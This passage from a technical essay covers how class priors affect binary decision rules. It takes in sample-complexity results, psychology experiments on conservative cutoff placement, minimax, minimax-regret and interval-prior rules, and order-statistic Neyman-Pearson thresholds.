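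*Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to prove that the result holds for any finite number of classes and possible answers. The rate depends on the class distributions and on which answers are suboptimal for which classes, but not on the priors or the cost of each suboptimal answer.

A wrong prior doesn't change the rate either, as long as it is fixed and isn't 0 or 1. The rule that assumes prior a has expected cost J(a) in a population where a is the true prior. In a population with prior π, the weight on one class is multiplied by π/a and the weight on the other by (1 − π)/(1 − a), so the expected cost is at most J(a) times the larger of these factors. For π = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the larger factor is 1.8.

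The prior remains more important when class 1 is a family of distributions that includes members very close to class 0. Datta and colleagues study tests of whether a mean is exactly 0 or has some other value drawn from a smooth prior. For large samples, the Bayes rule rejects 0 when the square of the sample mean, measured in standard errors, exceeds

ln n + 2 ln(prior odds of an exact 0) + a constant.

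Raising the prior odds ninefold moves this boundary as much as collecting 81 times as many observations.

### How the prior affects the number of observations needed

A result that holds as the sample size grows without limit doesn't determine how many observations a particular problem needs. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, quote a textbook's remark that the prior is "washed out for large sample sizes", and then work out how large the sample has to be. They assume equal costs. Let π be the prior of the rarer class and δ the overall error rate we want. Always choosing the more common class gives an error rate of π, so we need data only if δ is below π.

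Their formulas give the number of observations needed, up to constant factors, for distributions that are not too easy to tell apart. If the target error rate δ is at most π², the prior π no longer matters, and the number is proportional to ln(1/δ) divided by the Hellinger divergence. The Hellinger divergence is another measure of how different two distributions are, equal to 1 − ∫√(p0 p1). For a class with a prior of 1%, this applies to target error rates of 0.01% or less.

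If δ is between π/100 and π/4, the number of observations is instead proportional to

π ln(1/π) / I,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which one observation reduces our uncertainty about the class. The numerator is roughly the uncertainty before any observation, so the formula divides the total uncertainty by the reduction from a single observation. I also depends on the prior, because an observation can't reduce our uncertainty by much if we are already almost sure of the answer. For values of δ between π² and π/100, Pensia and colleagues break the problem into several easier ones with less extreme priors and combine the answers by majority vote. They prove that this is close to the best possible method.

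In the running example, reducing the error rate to a tenth of the better constant answer's error rate takes 3 observations per case if the classes are equally common, 7 if one case in a hundred belongs to class 1, and 10 if one in ten thousand does.

These numbers would be the same if class 0 were the rare one, because the two bell curves are mirror images. For other distributions, which class is rare can matter a great deal. Pensia and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no distributions, which we can picture as machines. A sound machine never makes a defective part, and 1% of a faulty machine's parts are defective. An inspector looks at n parts from one machine and has to decide whether the machine is sound or faulty.

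Suppose one machine in a hundred is faulty and the inspector wants an overall error rate of 0.1%. A single defective part proves that the machine is faulty. If there are none, the inspector answers "sound" and is wrong only when a faulty machine has made n good parts in a row. The overall probability of this is 0.01 × 0.99^n, so inspecting 230 parts is enough. The same number is enough if only one machine in ten thousand is faulty and the inspector wants an error rate of 0.001%, which is again a tenth of the prior.

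Now suppose that one machine in a hundred is sound and the rest are faulty. The inspector needs 687 parts to reach an error rate of 0.1%, because a run of good parts has to outweigh the strong presumption that the machine is faulty. That error rate is a tenth of the prior probability that a machine is sound. If only one machine in ten thousand is sound, a tenth of the prior is 0.001%, and reaching that error rate takes 1,146 parts.

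When sound machines are rare, a small sample may not lower the error rate at all. If one machine in a hundred is sound, the inspector's best answer is "faulty" until the 458th part, even if every part so far has been good. Until then, the lowest possible error rate stays at exactly 1%, the same as without inspection. By 596 parts it has fallen to a quarter of that. Pensia and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that doing slightly better than a constant answer can take almost as many observations as doing much better.

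A wrong prior is especially harmful when there are too few observations to change the best answer. After 230 good parts, an inspector who assumes that sound and faulty machines are equally common will call the machine sound. This policy gets 9.8% of machines wrong, while an inspector who knows the true prior calls every machine faulty and gets 1% wrong.

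## How people move their cutoffs when class frequencies change

Psychologists have tested whether people move their cutoffs to the Bayes-optimal point when class frequencies change. In these experiments, people usually move them in the right direction but not far enough, as if the class frequencies were closer to equal than they are.

### The task and its best cutoff

In a typical experiment, a dot appears on a screen and the observer presses a key to say which of two categories it came from. The dot's position follows a normal distribution in each category, and the distributions overlap, so the observer can't be right every time. Observers earn money or points for correct answers and usually find out after each trial whether they were right. The experimenter then makes one category more common, or raises the reward for identifying it correctly, and measures how far the cutoff moves.

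Psychologists call the likelihood-ratio threshold β. Let A be class 0 and B class 1, and let V be the reward for a correct answer in each category. If wrong answers earn nothing, the best threshold is

β = P(A)/P(B) × V(A)/V(B).

This is the Bayes threshold when the cost of an error is the reward missed. It equals 3 if A is three times as common as B (π = 25%) and the rewards are equal, or if the categories are equally common and a correct A pays three times as much as a correct B.

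Many papers give the cutoff as c, its distance in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means. The best c is ln β / d′, where d′ is the distance between the means. For β = 3, the best c in the running example is 0.55, which puts the cutoff at 1.55. If the means were one standard deviation apart, it would be 1.10. An observer whose threshold lies between 1 and the best threshold shows "conservative cutoff placement".

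### Unequal frequencies and unequal rewards

Eight paid observers in Texas did the dot task with category means either 1 or 2.16 standard deviations apart. In some sessions, A was three times as common as B. In others, the categories were equally common, but observers earned three cents for a correct A and one cent for a correct B. Each session had 480 trials with feedback and then 120 without. The last column of the table gives the median of the eight thresholds fitted to the trials without feedback.

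| What favours A | d′ | Threshold that earns most | Threshold that is right most often | Threshold that matches the frequencies | Median observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, 3:1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Frequency, 3:1 | 2.16 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Reward, 3:1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Reward, 3:1 | 2.16 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

The median observer moved the threshold too little in every row, especially when rewards were unequal and the categories were poorly separated. When A was both more common and carried the larger reward, the best threshold was 9, and the medians were 3.1 and 5.2. Individuals varied a lot. In the first row, thresholds ranged from 1.8 to 7.5, and two of the eight observers moved theirs too far.

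### Why people stop short

Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, attributed people's misplaced cutoffs to the shape of the reward curve. Expected reward changes very little near the best cutoff, which is also why a small mistake in the prior reduces it only slightly. They calculated that with equal rewards and equally common categories, a cutoff that is off by a whole standard deviation loses only about 10% of the reward or less. They argued that rewards determine the best cutoff but give people little incentive to use it. Raising the stakes increases the amount of money lost but not the percentage.

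Accuracy changes little near the best cutoff, which also makes that cutoff hard to find by trial and error. With 3:1 frequencies and d′ = 1, stopping half a standard deviation short of the best cutoff lowers accuracy from 77.7% to 76.3%. An observer would need about 7,000 trials at each of the two cutoffs before a difference that small exceeded twice its standard error.

The reward curve is steepest when the categories are moderately well separated. Missing the best cutoff by the same half a standard deviation lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points at d′ = 1, 2.6 points at 2.16 and 1.3 points at 4. If people stop adjusting because the curve is flat, they should get closer to the best cutoff at 2.16 than at 1, and the eight observers did. A model in which each observer stops at a fixed steepness of the curve fitted six of them better than a model with the same threshold for both separations.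 But people might also get closer because the task is easier. A test at d′ = 4 could separate the two explanations, because the task is easier still but the curve is flatter again.

Unequal rewards move people less than unequal frequencies do, and flatness can't explain the difference. A correct answer paid two cents in the frequency sessions, so the average reward at each cutoff was the same as in the reward sessions. Something other than expected reward must matter to the observers.

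An older explanation is probability matching, in which people give each answer about as often as its category occurs. If A makes up 75% of cases, a matcher answers A 75% of the time, while the best rule at d′ = 1 does so 88% of the time. Matching predicts conservative cutoffs, but the median observer moved the cutoff further than matching predicts in all four rows. It also predicts that unequal rewards won't move the cutoff. A looser version lets people add a constant to the matched share when rewards differ, but this doesn't explain why they moved their cutoffs further when the categories were easier to tell apart.

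A third possibility is that people want to be right as well as to earn money. The same cutoff achieves both when frequencies are unequal, but when rewards are unequal, earning the most means making more mistakes. Accuracy then falls from 69% to 61% at d′ = 1, but only from 86% to 83% at d′ = 2.16. People who dislike being wrong should therefore fall furthest short of the optimal cutoff in the third row of the table, and they did.

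A later experiment gave a sharper test by changing the feedback. Normally the screen shows what the observer would have earned with the correct answer. Here it showed what the best rule had earned on that trial, which was nothing whenever that rule was wrong. If people move their cutoff too little because they dislike being wrong, seeing the best rule make mistakes should help with unequal rewards but not with unequal frequencies. If they are matching probabilities, or trying to give both answers equally often, it should help with both. It helped only with unequal rewards, which fits a dislike of being wrong.

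Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, also found that people move their cutoffs less for unequal rewards than for unequal frequencies, even without feedback on individual answers. They recruited 319 people online to judge which of two squares contained more dots. Before some trials, a message said that one side was three times as likely to be correct, or that it would pay three points instead of one. When the message favoured the left, the median cutoff was 0.58 standard deviations from neutral for unequal odds (the best value was 0.76) and 0.19 for unequal rewards (the best value was 0.69). Slow learning from a flat reward curve can't explain this gap, because participants had no trial-by-trial rewards to learn from.

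The shortfall with unequal odds is less certain, because the side named in the message was correct on only 66% of trials, not the 75% implied by odds of 3:1. The best cutoff for the actual frequency was about 0.46, so the typical participant moved the cutoff too little for the announced odds but slightly too far for the actual ones.

### Observers who go too far

In one series of experiments, most observers moved their cutoffs too far when one category was more common. Maddox and Bohil (1998), in *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories*, showed people rectangles of varying height and width, or circles of varying size with a line at varying angles. The best boundary between the categories was a curve. Of the 24 observers who saw unequal frequencies, five used the best boundary, and 17 of the other 19 favoured the common category too strongly. On average, the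 log threshold of these 19 was about 3.5 times too large, which corresponds to a likelihood-ratio threshold of about 11 where 2 was best, or about 40 where 3 was best.

These averages assume that observers used a boundary of the right shape, but a more flexible boundary fitted better for 11 of the 19. Maddox and Bohil therefore also looked at the strip just beyond the best boundary, where the rarer category is the better answer. Observers chose the common category there 54.5% of the time when the frequencies were 2:1 and 52.3% when they were 3:1. This supports the direction of the error more than its size.

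Lack of practice doesn't explain the overshoot. It was largest in the first of four sessions and then shrank, but it levelled off with people still moving their cutoffs too far. Maddox and Bohil also tested the idea that people learn the common category first and treat the other as whatever is left over. Models built on that idea fitted worse for 23 of the 24 observers.

A flat reward curve could lead people to stop adjusting before they reach the best cutoff, whether they start too close to neutral or too far out. That fits the shrinking overshoot, but it doesn't explain why these observers started too far out.

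### Following a frequency that keeps changing

In most of these experiments, the frequencies stay the same for a whole session. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, changed them without warning every 80 to 120 trials. Observers sorted tilted ellipses into two categories, with d′ set at about 1.5, and learned the right answer after every trial. Category A's share changed between 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%.

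The same people did two versions of the task. In the covert version they pressed a key to name the category, so the researchers had to infer the cutoff from many answers. In the overt version they rotated a line to mark their cutoff before each ellipse appeared, which showed the cutoff on every trial but also made the task more deliberate.

No observer's answers were best described by a fixed cutoff. The overt cutoffs followed the jumps, but they also kept drifting between jumps, when the frequencies were constant. The simplest model that fitted well has two steps. After each trial, the observer updates a running estimate e of category A's share:

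new e = e + α(C − e),

where C is 1 if the ellipse came from A and 0 if it came from B. The observer then pulls the estimate towards 50% and uses

w × e + (1 − w) × 0.5

as the prior. The average α was 0.17 in the covert task and 0.22 in the overt one, which means that the estimate depends mostly on the last handful of trials. The average w was 0.58 and 0.74.

Suppose A's true share is 80% and the running estimate is exactly right. The model's observer still acts as if the share were 67% in the covert task and 72% in the overt one. The thresholds are then 2.1 and 2.6 respectively, when they should be 4, so the cutoff is conservative in both tasks.

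The pull towards 50% is reasonable given such a short memory. When the true share is 80%, the running estimate is typically off by 12 to 14 percentage points through chance variation in the recent cases. For the five shares in this experiment, ignoring the trials just after a jump, the average squared error is lowest when w is about 0.70 for the covert task's memory and 0.64 for the overt task's. The fitted values are in the same range. Forgetting so quickly is the larger mistake, because each frequency lasts about 100 trials.

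Norton and colleagues could not rule out a Bayesian model whose observer has wrong beliefs about how often the class frequencies change and which values they can take. It fitted about as well as the running average, which they preferred because it is simpler.

### Being told a frequency and learning it from cases

Conservative cutoffs are different from base-rate neglect, a well-known error in verbal problems. In a typical problem, people read how common a disease is and how often a test errs, then estimate the probability that someone with a positive result is ill. Many ignore how common the disease is. Maddox and Bohil note that people do much better when the problem gives counts of cases instead of probabilities.

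People don't have to calculate a probability in a cutoff task. If they ignored the class frequencies completely, they would leave the threshold at 1. Most observers move it, even when they are told the frequencies in words, as Zheng's participants were, so being told a frequency doesn't by itself lead people to ignore it.

Knowing the frequency doesn't guarantee a good cutoff either. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2025) told people that a category would make up 25%, 50% or 75% of trials. To check whether people had taken this in, they asked them to bet up to 99 cents on the category of the next trial. People bet more on the more common category and moved their cutoffs in its favour, but still missed the best cutoff. The 31 autistic and 46 non-autistic adults moved their cutoffs by similar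 amounts, although some theories hold that autistic people make less use of prior knowledge.

Both groups moved the cutoff further when the pattern was faint, as they should, but they also ended up further from the best value. The gap widened partly because the best c grows without limit as d′ approaches zero.

How well people learn class frequencies from cases depends on whether they classify the cases themselves or are simply shown the answers. Wismer and Bohil (2017), in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, had 84 students diagnose imaginary patients from the height of a bar. One disease was three times as common as the other, and d′ was 1. In training, half the students answered and then saw the right diagnosis, while the others only watched the bars and their diagnoses. After 300 training trials, the average threshold was 1.70 for those who had answered and 1.23 for those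 who had watched, when the best value was 3. Those who had answered were acting as if the rarer disease made up 37% of cases, and those who had watched as if it made up 45%, when it actually made up 25%.

Wismer and Bohil concluded that people learn class frequencies mainly without conscious reasoning. They gave students a memory task straight after the feedback to stop them thinking about it, and this made no difference to the students' thresholds. However, the students got about 95% of the memory items right, so they may still have been able to think about the feedback.

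The students had first practiced on equally common diseases, which might have taught them a neutral cutoff. A second experiment left out that practice, but students who answered during training still ended with an average threshold of only 1.47.

In the first experiment, final accuracy was 70% for those who had answered and 64% for those who had watched. Always naming the more common disease would have scored 75%. A steady threshold of 1.70 would have scored about 76%, so conservative placement alone doesn't explain the poor results. Variation in the cutoff from trial to trial could account for some of the rest. Winterfeldt and Edwards had warned that people have little reason to keep a cutoff steady, because it can vary enough to make a d′ of 2.0 look like 1.4 while reducing the reward by less than 10%.

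These experiments used different stimuli and rewards, so comparing their cutoffs can't settle whether people use a stated frequency better than a learned one. But people make different mistakes with each. A stated frequency is available from the first trial and doesn't fluctuate, but without feedback people may never find out that it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found the same cutoffs in both halves of their experiment, although the announced odds were too high throughout. Norton's observers had feedback and soon noticed real changes, but they also moved their cutoffs after chance runs of one category.

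## Decision rules for an unknown or partly known prior

Someone who doesn't know π can use the minimax rule, which minimizes the highest expected cost that any value of π could produce. For a fixed rule, the worst prior puts all the weight on the larger of two class-wise costs, c10 times the false-positive rate and c01 times the false-negative rate. Lowering the cutoff raises the first and reduces the second, so the larger is smallest when they are equal.

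In the running example with equal costs, the two classes have the same expected cost at a cutoff of 1, where the overall expected cost is 0.159 for any prior π. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the minimax cutoff falls to 0.25. The rule then raises false alarms on 40.1% of class 0 and misses 4.0% of class 1, so its expected cost is 0.401 at every prior.

### The least favourable prior

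When the class-wise costs are equal, the rule's cost line is horizontal, so it touches the Bayes cost curve at its maximum. The prior at that point is called least favourable because the lowest achievable expected cost is highest there. The minimax rule is the Bayes rule for this prior. Any other rule has at least as high an expected cost at this prior, so its worst-case cost can't be lower than the minimax rule's, which is the same at every prior.

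In the running example, the least favourable prior is 0.5 with equal costs and 0.31 when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) notes that practitioners often balance their training data because they suppose equal classes to be the most robust choice. This is true here with equal costs, but with the tenfold cost, designing for 0.5 gives a worst-case cost of 0.56 instead of 0.40.

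If the curve has a corner at its highest point, the minimax rule may have to randomize. The earlier test with low, middle and high results has its corner at π = 0.75. Calling middle and high results class 1 gives a worst-case error rate of 30%. If the rule also calls a randomly chosen one in six low results class 1, both error rates are 25%.

For classifiers learned from data, the least favourable prior usually has no formula. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues find it by alternately training a neural network for the current prior and moving the prior towards the class on which the network does worse. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) uses the same alternation to protect the worst-performing class when the class proportions may shift.

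The minimax rule makes many more errors than the Bayes rule when the true prior is far from the least favourable one. At π = 0.01 in the running example, it makes about 17 times as many. Always choosing the more common class makes fewer errors than the minimax rule whenever π is below 0.159 or above 0.841.

### Worst cost and worst excess cost

Minimising the worst-case cost can also lead to inaction. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a direct marketing campaign in which the minimax strategy assumes that there are no potential customers. Suppose a leaflet costs 1 to send and a sale brings in a net 10. Under this worst-case prior, every leaflet loses money, so the only way to avoid a loss is to send none.

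They propose minimising the largest excess cost instead, which decision theorists call minimax regret. Sending nothing does badly by this criterion because it forgoes 10 per person if everyone is a buyer. If the scores of non-buyers and buyers follow our two bell curves, the best cutoff is 0.25. The firm then writes to 96% of buyers and 40% of non-buyers. It makes a profit if more than about 4% of the people on its list are buyers, and loses 0.40 per person if none are.

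When π could take any value from 0 to 1 and correct answers carry the same loss in both classes, the two criteria give the same rule. They differ again once π is known to lie in a narrower range.

### When the prior lies in an interval

If a clinic is confident that π is between 0.05 and 0.30, it can use a Gamma-minimax rule, which is designed for a set of possible priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces the idea to Herbert Robbins in 1951. The rule is the ordinary minimax rule if the set contains every prior and the Bayes rule if it contains only one.

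In the running example with equal costs, the Bayes cost curve rises as π goes from 0.05 to 0.30, so the rule with the lowest worst cost is the Bayes rule for 0.30. Its cost line also rises with π, so its worst cost is at 0.30, where no rule does better. The lower end of the interval doesn't affect the cutoff, so the clinic could lower that end to 0.001 without changing the rule.

The worst excess cost depends on both ends, because the gap between the tangent and the curve grows as π moves away from the design prior a in either direction. Raising a increases the excess at the low end and reduces it at the high end, and the best a makes the two equal. Varshney and Varshney prove that for an interval from l to u this happens when

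J′(a) = (J(u) − J(l)) / (u − l),

which means that the tangent at a is parallel to the chord across the interval. Here J(0.05) = 0.0405 and J(0.30) = 0.1387, so the slope must be 0.393. That gives a design prior of about 0.163 and a cutoff of about 1.82.

| Rule | Design prior | Cutoff | Cost at π = 0.05 | Cost at π = 0.30 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax over all priors | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.118 |
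| Lowest worst cost in the interval | 0.30 | 1.42 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.047 |
| Neyman-Pearson, α = 0.05 | 0.216 | 1.645 | 0.066 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| Bayes rule for the midpoint | 0.175 | 1.78 | 0.057 | 0.150 | 0.016 |
| Lowest worst excess in the interval | 0.163 | 1.82 | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.014 |

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that the two criteria disagree because the lowest attainable expected cost varies with the prior. For the clinic, that minimum is 0.139 at π = 0.30 and 0.040 at π = 0.05. The worst-cost criterion suits a clinic that would be ruined by an expected cost above 0.14. For most others, it gives up a lot at π = 0.05 to save 0.014 at π = 0.30. Its expected cost at π = 0.05 is 0.088, whereas always answering class 0 would give 0.05.

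Either guarantee applies only if π lies in the interval. If π is 0.6, the rule with the lowest worst-case excess cost has an excess cost of 0.117, more than eight times its guaranteed maximum.

### A decision-maker with room for only K priors

Sometimes each case has its own known prior, but the decision-maker can't use a separate cutoff for each. Varshney and Varshney (2008) imagine a referee who knows that some players foul more often than others, but can sort them into only K groups by how often they foul. The referee treats everyone in a group as having the same prior. The problem is to choose the borders between groups and the prior that represents each group.

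One can choose the groups and their representative priors by starting from a guess and alternating two steps until nothing changes. The first step keeps the representative priors fixed and assigns each case to the group whose rule has the lowest expected cost for it, so the border between two groups is the prior at which their cost lines cross. The second step keeps the borders fixed and replaces each representative with the mean prior of its group's members, which minimises the average excess cost. The result may be only a local optimum, so it helps to repeat the procedure from several starting points.

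In the running example, suppose the cases' priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single group has a representative of 0.5 and an average excess cost of 0.046. Two groups, with representatives of 0.25 and 0.75, reduce the cost to 0.015, and three reduce it to 0.007. Varshney and Varshney likewise found a "very large" improvement from one group to two when the class means were one standard deviation apart.

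Their 2013 paper minimises the largest excess instead of the average excess. The borders between groups satisfy the same condition as before, but the parallel-slopes rule now determines each representative. One group gives the ordinary minimax rule, with a largest excess of 0.159 in the running example. Two groups give representatives of 0.21 and 0.79 and a largest excess of 0.049. With many groups, doubling K divides the largest excess by about four.

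### Referees, police officers and employers

The 2008 paper also uses the model to explain racial bias. Suppose a decision-maker meets members of one race more often and has a limited number of categories to divide between two races. Giving more categories to the race met more often minimises the average cost. The decision-maker then uses cruder priors for people of the other race and makes worse decisions about them, even if the two populations are identical and the decision-maker bears no ill will. Varshney and Varshney cite laboratory studies in which people make more errors of both kinds when recognising faces of another race.

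Varshney and Varshney then turn to field studies in which referees call more fouls on players of another race, police search more cars driven by people of another race, and employers reject more applicants of another race. Cruder categories alone don't predict this. In the running example with evenly spread priors, a referee with one category and a referee with unlimited categories both call a foul on half of all plays if the two errors are equally bad. If a missed foul is four times as bad as a false call, the first referee calls fouls on 67% of plays and the second on 61%. They conclude that referees, police officers and employers all prefer a false alarm to a miss.

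That conclusion assumes the model is correct. The field studies don't measure anyone's costs or categories, and, as Varshney and Varshney acknowledge, nobody knows which plays were fouls, so more calls could mean more false alarms or fewer misses. A referee who holds a lower cutoff for players of another race would produce the same pattern. The model therefore shows that limited memory could produce unequal treatment without hostility, but it gives no evidence that hostility is absent.

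### Averaging over possible priors

A Bayesian may object that the clinic doesn't need to plan for the worst case, because it can assign a probability to each possible value of π and average over them. A fixed rule's expected cost is linear in π, so its average over those values equals its cost at the mean of π. The best rule for a single decision is therefore the Bayes rule for the mean. A clinic that thinks every value between 0.05 and 0.30 equally likely should use the Bayes rule for π = 0.175.

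Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that someone whose probability for an event differs from the average of the probabilities they think might be correct would accept bets that are certain to lose. When the two are equal, the second layer of probabilities leads to the same decisions as the first. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares an ordinary coin with one made in a dishonest gambler's basement. If we have no idea which way the second coin is biased, we should bet on its next toss as though it were fair.

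Two clinics can start with the same cutoff but differ in how much new evidence should change it. Suppose one clinic knows that π is 0.175, and another thinks 0.05 and 0.30 are equally likely. The second clinic's mean for π is also 0.175, so both start with a cutoff of 1.78. If the first patient turns out to belong to class 1, the second clinic's mean rises to 0.264 and its cutoff should drop to 1.51. The first clinic should keep its cutoff because it already knows π.

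The prospect of learning can change the first decision. In an example from *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, a gambling box is equally likely to be one that pays out $2 with probability 90% or one that never pays. The first coin therefore has a 45% chance of winning. If the coins are worth a dollar each, a gambler should not play a box known to pay 45% of the time, because the expected return is less than the stake. But it is worth risking a few coins on the unknown box, because a single win proves that it pays 90% of the time. A screening programme is in a similar position if it learns the true class only of people who test positive. A low cutoff at the start leads to extra colonoscopies but reveals more about π.

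A large batch of unlabeled cases can be used to estimate the prior. In the running example, the expected value of an observation is 2π, so half the sample average estimates π. Robbins considered many simultaneous decisions between normal distributions with means of −1 and 1, which is the running example shifted one unit to the left. He found a rule whose average loss comes close to that of the best fixed cutoff for the batch's actual class proportions, whatever they are. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* extends the result to other pairs of distributions.

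The mean is also not enough when harm isn't proportional to the number of errors. With a cutoff of 1.78, the clinic expects about 1,030 errors per 10,000 patients if π is known to be 0.175. If π is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.30, the average is the same, but the clinic will make either about 570 errors or about 1,500. A hospital that can cope with at most 1,200 would expect to stay within its limit in the first case, but would have about a 50% chance of exceeding it in the second.

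The minimax user can also reply, even for a single decision, that nobody can be sure the mean is right. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone unsure of a probability should be certain of the distribution over its possible values. A small error in that distribution can change a decision, just as an error in the original probability can. This criticism is fair if someone made up the distribution to get an answer, but much weaker if the distribution is based on the priors at fifty similar clinics. The minimax user also acts on a prior without evidence for it, the least favourable one, but the minimax guarantee holds even if that prior is wrong.

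For the clinic with the interval, the choice of rule matters little in practice, since the midpoint rule's largest excess is 0.016, against 0.014 for the rule designed to minimise it. The choice matters more when the possible priors cover a wide range. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) offers a compromise based on a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen by the user. The resulting rule achieves at least a fraction λ of the Bayes rule's improvement in average excess cost, and adds at most the same fraction of its additional worst-case excess. Simply setting the cutoff halfway between the minimax and Bayes cutoffs can also work well. If the best guess is 0.1 but any prior is possible, the halfway cutoff is 1.55, which achieves 81% of the improvement at π = 0.1 with 44% of the additional worst-case cost.

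### Protecting one error rate

The Neyman-Pearson rule needs neither a prior nor a set of possible priors, and its cap on false alarms holds whatever π is. In the running example, the minimax rule for equal costs is the Neyman-Pearson rule with α = 15.9%, the cap at which the two error rates are equal. A stricter cap lowers the error rate on class 0 and raises it on class 1. With a 5% cap, misses would make up 29% of all cases if π were 0.8.

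Brown's lecture slides, *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2011), suggest the Neyman-Pearson rule for cases where the prior is hard to determine or the two risks can't be weighed against each other. The second reason is stronger, because the minimax rules also work without a known prior but still need the costs. If the clinic decides that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the minimax cutoff over all priors moves from 1 to 0.77, while the Neyman-Pearson cutoff stays at 1.645 unless the cap on the false-alarm rate changes.

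## Setting a Neyman-Pearson threshold from a finite sample

The Neyman-Pearson cutoff for the running example, 1.645, comes from knowing that class 0 has a standard normal distribution. Usually we don't know p0 or p1 and have only a set of labelled cases. A classifier trained on them gives each new case a score, with higher scores for cases that look more like class 1. A cutoff on the score gives the Neyman-Pearson rule if the scores rank cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio, and otherwise the rule loses some power. Either way, we have to choose the cutoff from a sample of class 0 scores.

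### Why meeting the cap on the sample is not enough

Suppose we set aside 100 class 0 cases before training, score them afterwards, and choose the cutoff so that exactly five of them score above it. The false-positive rate on this sample is 5%. The population rate exceeds 5% if the cutoff lies below the true 95th percentile of class 0 scores, which happens when 95 or more of the 100 scores fall below that percentile. On average 95 of them do, so the population rate exceeds 5% in more than half of all samples (62%). With 500 cases and 25 above the cutoff, it does so in 55% of samples. A larger sample brings the population rate closer to 5%, but the chance that it is above 5% stays at about half.

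Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on the same two bell curves as the running example. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, and about half of the resulting cutoffs gave false-positive rates above the 5% cap. Averaging the false-positive rate over five parts of the data (cross-validation) did no better.

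### The order-statistic method

Tong, Feng and Li's remedy is to choose a slightly higher cutoff, with a margin that depends on the sample size. The user picks the cap α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance that the resulting rule breaks the cap. The method then has four steps.

1. Split the class 0 cases at random into two halves. Train any classifier on one half together with all the class 1 cases.
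2. Score the other half, which contains n cases, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, work out the probability v(k) that a cutoff at the k-th lowest score breaks the cap.
4. Use the score with the lowest rank for which v(k) is at most δ.

The third step needs only the binomial distribution. The k-th lowest score lies below the true 1 − α quantile of class 0 scores exactly when at least k of the n scores do. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so

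v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. If scores can tie, the true probability may be lower than v(k) but not higher.

The formula does not depend on the classifier or on the shape of the score distribution, so the method works with logistic regression, random forests or neural networks. A badly trained classifier reduces power but does not make a violation of the cap more likely.

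The safest cutoff available is the highest held-out score, at k = n. It breaks the cap only if all n scores fall below the true quantile, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The method can therefore work only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 the right side is 58.4, so we need 59 held-out class 0 cases, or 118 in all if half go into training. Relaxing the cap to 10% reduces the 59 to 29, and relaxing the tolerance to 10% instead reduces it to 45. (The paper prints these last two figures the wrong way round.)

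The minimum matters most when class 0 is rare. Researchers in this field often choose the labels so that the error they cap is the worse one, which can make sick patients class 0. Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where class 0 was the cases in which a killing began. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations were in class 0. Half of them is 30, too few to cap the share of missed killings at 5% even with a tolerance of 10%. For random forests, Tong and colleagues suggested a cap of 20% if political scientists wanted to keep false alarms to at most 40% of the other cases.

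### The power given up for the guarantee

With 500 held-out cases and α = δ = 0.05, the method chooses the 484th lowest score as the cutoff, which leaves 16 scores above it instead of 25. The chance of exceeding the cap is then 3.4%. At rank 483 it would be 5.6%, just over the tolerance. The table gives the results for the running example, using the observation itself as the score. "Typical" means the median over repeated samples.

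| Held-out class 0 cases | Scores above the cutoff | Chance of breaking the cap | Typical false-positive rate | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 45% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 224 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 62% |
| p0 known | | 0% | 5% | 64% |

At the minimum sample size, the guarantee costs about 25 percentage points of power. With 500 cases it costs about 7.

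Adding held-out cases can lower power. With 59 to 92 cases, the cutoff has to be the highest score, and the highest of 92 scores is usually higher than the highest of 59. Typical power therefore falls from 39% at 59 cases to 33% at 92. It jumps to 46% at 93 cases, when the method can use the second-highest score. Someone with 92 held-out cases would do better to move 33 of them into the training set.

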